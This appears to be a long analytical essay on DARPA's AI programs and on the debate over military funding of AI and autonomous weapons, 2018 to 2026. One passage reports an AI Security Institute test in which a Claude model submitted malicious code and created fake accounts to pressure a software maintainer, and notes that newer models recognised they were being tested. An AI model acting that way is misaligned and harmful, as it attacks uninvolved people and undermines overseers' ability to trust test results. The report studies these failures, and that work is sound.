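DARPA responded to large language models mainly by focusing on whether people could trust them. It conceived its next initiative, AI Forward, before ChatGPT came out, and held two workshops for it in the summer of 2023. Turek told DefenseScoop that engineers were building AI largely by trial and error, like people who drive trucks over a bridge to see whether it falls down and then rebuild it. He wanted a theory that would let engineers predict a system's behavior from its parts.

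In DARPA's *AI Forward Recap Q&A* (2023), Kathleen Fisher, then director of the Information Innovation Office, called the moment an "inflection point". She said that AI had extraordinary new abilities but was not trustworthy, and that researchers struggled to understand why it worked in some cases. About 200 participants in AI Forward produced some 800 ideas and narrowed them to 35. The most popular themes included aligning AI with human intentions and defending against AI-enabled attacks. As a result, DARPA planned three small exploratory projects, one more than it had first intended. Fisher said the agency should put its resources into important work that would not otherwise happen.

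In March 2024, Turek told CSIS that he was more uncertain about which technical approach was right than at any other time in his career. He did not know how far current methods could go, but he was skeptical that they guaranteed anything like human-level intelligence, and thought better architectures and algorithms would be critical. He therefore thought DARPA should prepare for the possibility that language models would become broadly intelligent, but also fund hybrid systems, which might need less data, be easier to inspect and run on military devices with no internet connection.

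Turek's skepticism was common among researchers. AI Now Institute (2025), which is critical of the AI industry, cites a survey in which 84 percent of responding members of a leading AI association called the neural networks behind large models "insufficient to achieve AGI", or artificial general intelligence. Models have improved a great deal since then, which weakens the case for a low ceiling on their abilities. But larger training runs account for only part of the improvement. Velasquez and colleagues note that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 also use more computing power while working out an answer. Turek's view that new methods would matter is therefore compatible with industry's success.

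DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) describes a program, developed with the National Science Foundation, in which frontier companies build the large models and universities study how to interpret them, control them and protect them from attack. DARPA says these problems matter to national security but attract too little private research because they lack immediate commercial uses. The program plans to revise its list of challenges every six months. The second list, which appears in GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, adds AI assurance, including how to verify scientific results from systems that exceed human expertise.

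AI Forge covers two of the problems DARPA complained about in 2018, poor explanations and weak guarantees, but not how to make AI adapt or learn from less data. DARPA may be funding those subjects elsewhere, but in this program it has left industry to build more capable AI.

The claim that companies neglect the remaining problems is only partly true, since Anthropic, for instance, has its own interpretability team. The claim is more persuasive for specifically military needs. Turek told CSIS that a company can choose where to sell AI, while an enemy may force the military to use it in difficult conditions. He also mentioned DARPA's experiments with AI in air combat, which has no commercial market.

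### The difference in money

DARPA would have been unlikely to win a race to build the largest models. AI Next averaged about $400 million a year. In 2025, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent roughly a thousand times that on capital, about $410 billion according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026).

The comparison exaggerates the gap in research. Capital spending pays for data centers and equipment, much of which serves customers, and 2025 was after the campaign's five years. CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership* puts all US private investment in AI at over $109 billion in 2024, which is not purely research either. The cost of training a single model gives a better sense of scale. Velasquez and colleagues cite an estimate of $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. AI Next's entire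 budget, which covered roughly 50 programs, would have paid for about ten such training runs.

So DARPA could not have tested the scaling hypothesis at the frontier by itself. It could have taken the hypothesis more seriously in 2018, but its small budget was a good reason to work on something else.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition that ended in August 2025, offers some support for hybrid systems, though it came after AI Next's five years and so is evidence about DARPA's later approach. Teams built systems to find and repair software security flaws without human help. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave $350,000 in credits for their language models in the final.

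Organizers planted flaws in real open-source software, and the seven finalists' systems searched 54 million lines of code. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. DARPA had originally counted 70 planted flaws, so some early reports give lower percentages.

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
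|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 37% | 86% |
| Planted flaws patched | 25% | 68% |

The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. On average, each task cost about $152 and teams took 45 minutes to submit a patch. These are DARPA's figures for its own contest, but the agency has released several of the systems for others to inspect.

Turek had speculated in 2024 that a good entry might combine language models with older symbolic tools, since programs consist of symbols that follow rules. In The Record's *DARPA announces $4 million winner of AI code review competition* (2025), Taesoo Kim, the leader of the winning group, Team Atlanta, said his team had combined AI with traditional analysis tools, while some rivals relied more heavily on AI. "Giving up on traditional tools is not the way to go," he said.

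Kim had worked on such tools for a decade, so he had some reason to value them. The teams differed in many other ways, and DARPA did not run a language model alone for comparison. The contest shows that a hybrid system could win in 2025, but not how much the traditional tools contributed or whether newer models still need them as much.

### The four faults in late 2026

Industry's progress looks uneven when set against the four faults that DARPA named in 2018.

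**Data needs.** This fault remains, but it has largely shifted from the user to the developer. A user can now give a language model a new task with a few examples, where a second-wave classifier might have needed thousands of labeled images, but the model's developer needs far more data than before. Turek told CSIS that leading systems trained on essentially everything on the internet, and that even the government's large holdings of satellite imagery did not compare. *How large language models need symbolism* (Deng and Li, 2025) argues that scaling laws work only where data are abundant. This is a serious limit for the military, which may have few examples of a new weapon or a rare event. Forecast International's *Where Is Artificial Intelligence in Defense Heading?* (2025) gives the example of the first minutes of a missile launch.

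Hybrid methods may help here. Velasquez and colleagues report that an off-road driving system that used known physical laws predicted a vehicle's motion as well as the best existing methods, with 1 percent of the training data. Sandeep Neema, a co-author, had managed DARPA's Assured Autonomy program, and the paper is openly an argument for hybrid AI. The result also concerns a problem whose physics people already understand.

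Industry has made the most progress on adaptation. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reports that this length was about an hour in March 2025 and is doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. Work of that length usually involves unexpected problems, so a model that could not adapt would be unlikely to finish it.

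However, METR's tasks mostly involve software, and the 27-hour figure is for tasks with checkable answers. They do not test how AI would perform on a ship in contested waters. They also do not show whether large models have solved the problem L2M worked on, since a model can adapt during a task without permanently learning anything from it.

Language models still can't reliably explain their answers, although researchers now have better tools for studying the problem. A model can easily produce an explanation, but as Gregory Allen remarked in the CSIS interview, the explanation often has nothing to do with the actual cause. Researchers therefore try to read the model's internal activity directly. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team was moving away from trying to explain neural networks completely, which had proved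 difficult. Translating internal activity into text was going better, and Anthropic already used such tools in monitoring its models, but the team did not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. This assessment is more credible because the team has every reason to want the research to succeed.

XAI also aimed to help ordinary users decide when to rely on a system. A tool that helps Anthropic's specialists monitor a model does not do that, and XAI's own studies showed how difficult it is.

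Industry has done least about the lack of guarantees on how a model will behave. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute, examines a July 2026 test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted. When researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often. The model's stated judgment did not guarantee its conduct, since it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful.

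The test ran with cyber safeguards switched off, so it does not show how often a deployed model would do this. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, which makes it hard to know whether they would behave as well outside a test.

A model's output is easier to guarantee than its behavior. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026). The proof was in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community confirmed it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Nobody had to trust Claude, because the checker would have rejected a faulty step. DARPA favored hybrid systems of this kind, though here the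 machine-learning component was a company's model. The method works when people can state formally what counts as a correct answer. They can do so for a theorem and some properties of software, but not for whether a blurred shape in a drone image is a tank.

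## Objections to military funding of AI research, 2018 to 2026

Some critics would object to research like AI Next's even if it met all its goals. They argue that trustworthy AI makes it easier to build and accept autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. Others think AI is too unreliable to put in weapons, or that military money steers academic research toward war. These objections can conflict, because more reliable AI would ease the worry about malfunctions but also remove one of commanders' main reasons for keeping people in control.

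Most of this criticism is about military AI in general. Searches found no statement on AI Next from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) or Human Rights Watch, all prominent opponents of autonomous weapons.

### The Google protest

DARPA announced AI Next three months after Google said it would leave Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used machine learning to label objects in drone footage for human analysts. About 4,000 Google employees had signed a letter of protest, according to Castelino's *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (2018). Google also promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons. Harwell reported that some AI researchers saw DARPA's new funding as a message that someone else would help the military if Google would not.

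ICRAC's open letter *Researchers in Support of Google Employees* had 1,179 signatures by June 25, 2018, including that of deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. The signatories warned that once commanders saw object-recognition software as reliable, they would be tempted to reduce or even remove human review. They also wrote that military funding's historical role in computing "should not determine the field's path going forward". The letter came out before AI Next, so it criticized the kind of work DARPA was about to fund, not the campaign itself.

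The campaigners' publications after the launch did not discuss AI Next either. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities 2018* (2021) covers Google and Maven but not DARPA. Human Rights Watch's *Deadly US Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is about the Pentagon's AI strategy. These groups wanted a treaty to ban a type of weapon, so a research campaign with many possible uses may have been a poor target for them.

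### Trust and autonomous weapons

The Center for Public Integrity applied the worry about trust to AI Next, which it described as an effort to make AI systems "more trusted and accepted by military commanders". It cited an August 2018 Pentagon strategy document, which said that AI was already technically able to choose targets and fire, but that commanders hesitated to hand over control, partly because they lacked confidence in machine reasoning. If so, distrust was helping to hold back autonomous weapons, and DARPA was funding research to reduce that distrust.

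*Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) quotes the 2022 solicitation for ANSR, DARPA's program on hybrid systems, in which the agency described trust as "key to DoD's success in adoption of autonomy". The solicitation concerned surveillance, logistics, planning and command, not weapons specifically.

DARPA replies that trustworthy AI is the safeguard, because a commander who could judge a system's reliability would refuse a weapon that did not work well. XAI's results were mixed, so it is unclear whether research gives people this ability.

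### Air Combat Evolution

Supporters and critics of military funding for AI research disagree about whether the result of DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program (ACE) is a success or a warning. According to DARPA's *ACE*, the program used dogfighting, or close-range air combat, as a test problem for increasing "trust in combat autonomy". Part of the work was to measure and calibrate pilots' trust. Tim Grayson, who directed the DARPA office that ran the program, said in 2020 that it was ultimately about "teaching humans to trust autonomy".

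ACE began with simulated F-16s. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that the AI pilots won all five simulated fights against human pilots, but had not yet been trained to follow safety rules. In September 2023, AI flew a modified F-16, the X-62A, against an F-16 flown by a human, with a safety pilot in the X-62A's cockpit. Officials called the results impressive but withheld the AI's win-loss record on national security grounds (Breaking Defense, 2024), so outsiders don't know how well it fought.

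DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) presents the flights as a foundation for "ethical, trusted, human-machine teaming". Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall called them "a transformational moment". GZERO Media's *The military jet that acts alone* contrasts this enthusiasm with the United Nations' position that using autonomous weapons against people is a "moral line that we must not cross".

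Noel Sharkey, a spokesperson for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, told Fortune (2020) that giving an AI system the final word was dangerous. He was criticizing an Air Force test of AI on a U-2 spy plane, which was separate from ACE, and searches found no statement from the campaign on ACE itself. The campaign argues that autonomous weapons could kill civilians by mistake and could make war more likely because fewer soldiers would die. ACE's safety record does not rebut the second argument, since a safer and more effective robot fighter would reduce soldiers' deaths further.

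It is unclear whether ACE belonged to AI Next. It did if the campaign covered all of DARPA's AI investments, as Walker said, but searches found no DARPA document that lists it as part of the campaign. Shephard Media's *Air Combat Evolution programme progresses to next phase* places it within Mosaic Warfare, DARPA's concept of spreading one platform's functions across many crewed and uncrewed systems. ACE was also meant to apply existing AI, so it provides little evidence about the search for a third wave.

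DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was flying a newly converted F-16 in tests at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The tests are part of a joint effort with the Air Force that began in ACE. Shephard Media's *AI-controlled F-16s advance towards autonomous multi-aircraft operations in US* reports that DARPA plans to move from single aircraft to several flying together, and that the results should inform the Air Force's program for uncrewed combat aircraft.

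### Unreliable AI in weapons

When AI Next launched, Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor who had worked on AI policy at the Pentagon in 2013, told the Center for Public Integrity that people worried about algorithms that cannot adapt to a complex reality "and thus malfunction in unpredictable ways". Such a failure matters far more in a weapon than in a Google search. Horowitz was not arguing against the research, and he added that senior leaders would be more likely to want AI systems that could prove they were using common sense.

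DARPA funded work on AI that can handle novelty, meaning situations that violate a system's assumptions. Its 2019 solicitation, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)*, issued six months after the AI Next announcement, said that past approaches to AI had not succeeded at this. DARPA planned for some teams to write software that generated surprises, for example by changing the size of a game board or how the pieces move. Other teams would build AI to notice the changes and respond well, and a government team would then test the AI on a military task. DARPA's *SAIL-ON* marks the program as complete but gives no results.

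Reliability is harder to define when experts disagree about the right answer. In the Moment, a program DARPA began in 2022, deals with such decisions, starting with battlefield triage, where medics must choose whom to treat first. Its researchers try to match an algorithm's choices to those of people whom others already trust. Such a system could help an overwhelmed medic, but someone has to decide whose judgment it should copy, for instance on whether to treat a badly wounded civilian before a less badly wounded soldier. Someone also has to answer for a fatal mistake. A method for delegating triage decisions could also spread to other life-and-death decisions, such as targeting.

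DARPA has since sought a benchmark for the ethics of autonomous systems through a program called ASIMOV, which is based on "military operational values", the principles that guide military personnel. Such a benchmark could show whether a machine follows those values, but it could not settle many critics' objection that the values themselves allow too much.

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is a 2012 directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban the weapons or specify how much judgment is appropriate. The department revised the directive in 2023 but kept that standard. In 2019 Human Rights Watch had called the policy "meek" and feared that a weaker one would replace it. It argued that without a treaty, promises of self-restraint were "unlikely to last long".

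The Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon's $2 billion gamble on artificial intelligence* (2018), an article about AI Next, quotes Defense Secretary Jim Mattis as saying that a war fought "completely on automatic pilot" would no longer serve a political purpose. It also describes a paper by Regina Surber, an adviser to a peace foundation in Geneva. Surber acknowledged that autonomous weapons could save lives on both sides, but warned that people might be unable to explain why a machine had chosen a particular target. DARPA was trying to solve the same problem with XAI.

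### Military money and academic research

*Basic Research, Lethal Effects* is the fullest academic critique of the Pentagon's AI funding. Widder, Gururaja and Suchman started with 46,175 US government solicitations and kept the 9,292 from the Department of Defense. They then kept only PDF files, which left 7,187 documents from 2007 to 2023. They used software to search and group these, then read a selection closely.

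Widder and colleagues argue that the label "basic research" shelters scientists from moral questions about how the military will use their work. A 2024 fellowship solicitation defines basic research as having no specific applications in mind, but requires the work to relate to "long-term national security needs". In another example, Carnegie Mellon University's computer science school counted Crusher, an autonomous tactical vehicle, as "non-weapons" research because the university had not put weapons on it.

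They also describe a pattern they call "one small problem", in which a solicitation praises a method, names a remaining flaw, and uses the flaw to justify more funding. For example, a 2021 solicitation credits reinforcement learning, which trains AI by trial and error, with "dramatic success" at games but expresses doubt that it will work on practical problems.

The paper does not name AI Next, but the campaign's launch fits the pattern. DARPA credited statistical learning with great successes, listed four of its flaws and offered $2 billion to fix them. But nearly any honest request for research would fit, because nobody needs to fund work on a method that has no flaws. The pattern is suspicious only if the flaw is trivial or invented, and the four that DARPA listed were real.

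The study also has some evidence that influence runs both ways, and Widder and colleagues write of "mutual enlistment". Techniques appear in the solicitations shortly after they become prominent in academic research. In 2017 and 2018, several solicitations ruled out deep learning, and one described its "crippling fragility". By 2020 and 2021, solicitations treated its military use as inevitable while still listing serious weaknesses. The military seems to have followed the field's enthusiasm more than it set the field's direction.

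The paper draws on solicitations, which show what an agency hoped to fund, not which contracts it signed or what researchers produced. The paper says that studying contracts would deepen the work, and it calls its analysis "indicative" rather than comprehensive. It does not count how often the "one small problem" pattern occurs, and its main examples of the pattern come from three Defense Department programs that are separate from DARPA's.

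The paper's reading of DARPA covers a few documents chosen from 101 search results and contains an error about one program. The paper criticizes SAIL-ON for treating social skill as a matter of matching mental models, and says this kept a program about "open-world novelty" inside a closed world. But the passages it quotes appear word for word in *Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST)* (2019), the solicitation for a different program, which DARPA issued three days after SAIL-ON's. The criticism may be fair to ASIST, whose agents would work with people in a virtual testbed, but it does not apply to SAIL-ON. The SAIL-ON solicitation still supports the paper's broader argument, since it opens its case for the research with the military's need for AI that can handle surprises.

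Widder and colleagues' reading of ECOLE, a DARPA program from 2022, is better supported. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Wanted* (2022) describes ECOLE's goal as computers that analyze large amounts of data and work with people to resolve ambiguities, which sounds harmless. Widder and colleagues show that the solicitation was about analyzing images, video and documents for urgent military tasks, and they connect it to "pattern of life" analysis, the tracking of people's routine behavior. ICRAC's letter had objected to strikes that rely on such patterns, but the link from ECOLE to any strike is an inference.

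The authors have their own views and interests, some of which they disclose. Gururaja received some military funding, though not for this study. Carnegie Mellon, where he was based, got 42 percent of its research funding from the Defense Department. Suchman is the first signatory listed on ICRAC's letter.

### What AI professionals think

A survey published in 2020 by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, suggests that the Google protesters did not represent their industry. Of the 160 US AI professionals surveyed, about 38 percent were positive about working on Pentagon-funded projects, nearly 40 percent were neutral, and less than a quarter were negative. Interesting research and the chance to do good were the most compelling reasons to take part, while the most common reasons to refuse were discomfort with how the military would use the technology and fear of causing harm.

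The survey sample was small and came from industry, so it is weak evidence about academics. Just over half of the respondents had worked for an employer with Pentagon contracts, and they tended to be more positive. Only a minority of respondents trusted the government or the military to develop AI in the public interest.

The survey also supports part of the academic critique. Respondents were more willing to accept Pentagon money if it paid only for basic research, so the label "basic research" seems to affect their decisions. But basic research is usually further from a weapon than applied research is, so someone can reasonably accept money for one and refuse it for the other without being deceived by the label.

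*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and Its Applications* (Simmons-Edler et al., 2025) suggests that researchers could also help write the rules for military AI. It proposes defining AI weapons by their behavior, because existing frameworks do not separate the risks of modern AI from those of older autonomous weapons.

### Autonomous weapons in 2026

By 2026 the dispute had largely moved from research to weapons programs and commercial models. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, reported that Congress had provided $200 million for Replicator, a Pentagon drone program aimed at countering China, with another $300 million expected. The total would exceed AI Next's average annual budget. Public Citizen and other groups complained that the Pentagon had not said clearly whether Replicator involved autonomous weapons. The Brennan Center's *Business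 of Military AI* similarly objects that the public lacks basic information about what AI the Pentagon is adopting and whether it is safe.

Pentagon policy has also moved toward faster adoption of AI. The Nation (2026), a left-wing magazine, reported in April that the Pentagon's new AI strategy included seven projects to put AI into warfare, intelligence and administration within months, and that the strategy treated procedural safeguards as liabilities. This is a critic's description, but it resembles what Human Rights Watch feared in 2019.

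Google's employees forced the company out of Maven in 2018, but later resistance came from a company itself. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, Anthropic lost a $200 million Pentagon contract and faced a government blacklist after it refused to loosen its restrictions on autonomous weapons and surveillance. OpenAI had changed its policy to allow national security uses. The Pentagon can now look for another supplier when a company refuses, much as researchers had predicted when DARPA announced AI Next.

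Keeping a person in charge may also protect less than it seems to. A former senior military official told Defense One (2026) that pressure to find more targets grows as a conflict goes on. The same article cites an Air Force Research Laboratory paper which found that large language models can make users think more alike. An officer who approves targets quickly, with an AI system's advice, may add little independent judgment. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) therefore proposes that Congress set a minimum decision time before an autonomous system can use lethal force. Such a law would give people time to think but would reduce the speed that makes these weapons attractive to the military.
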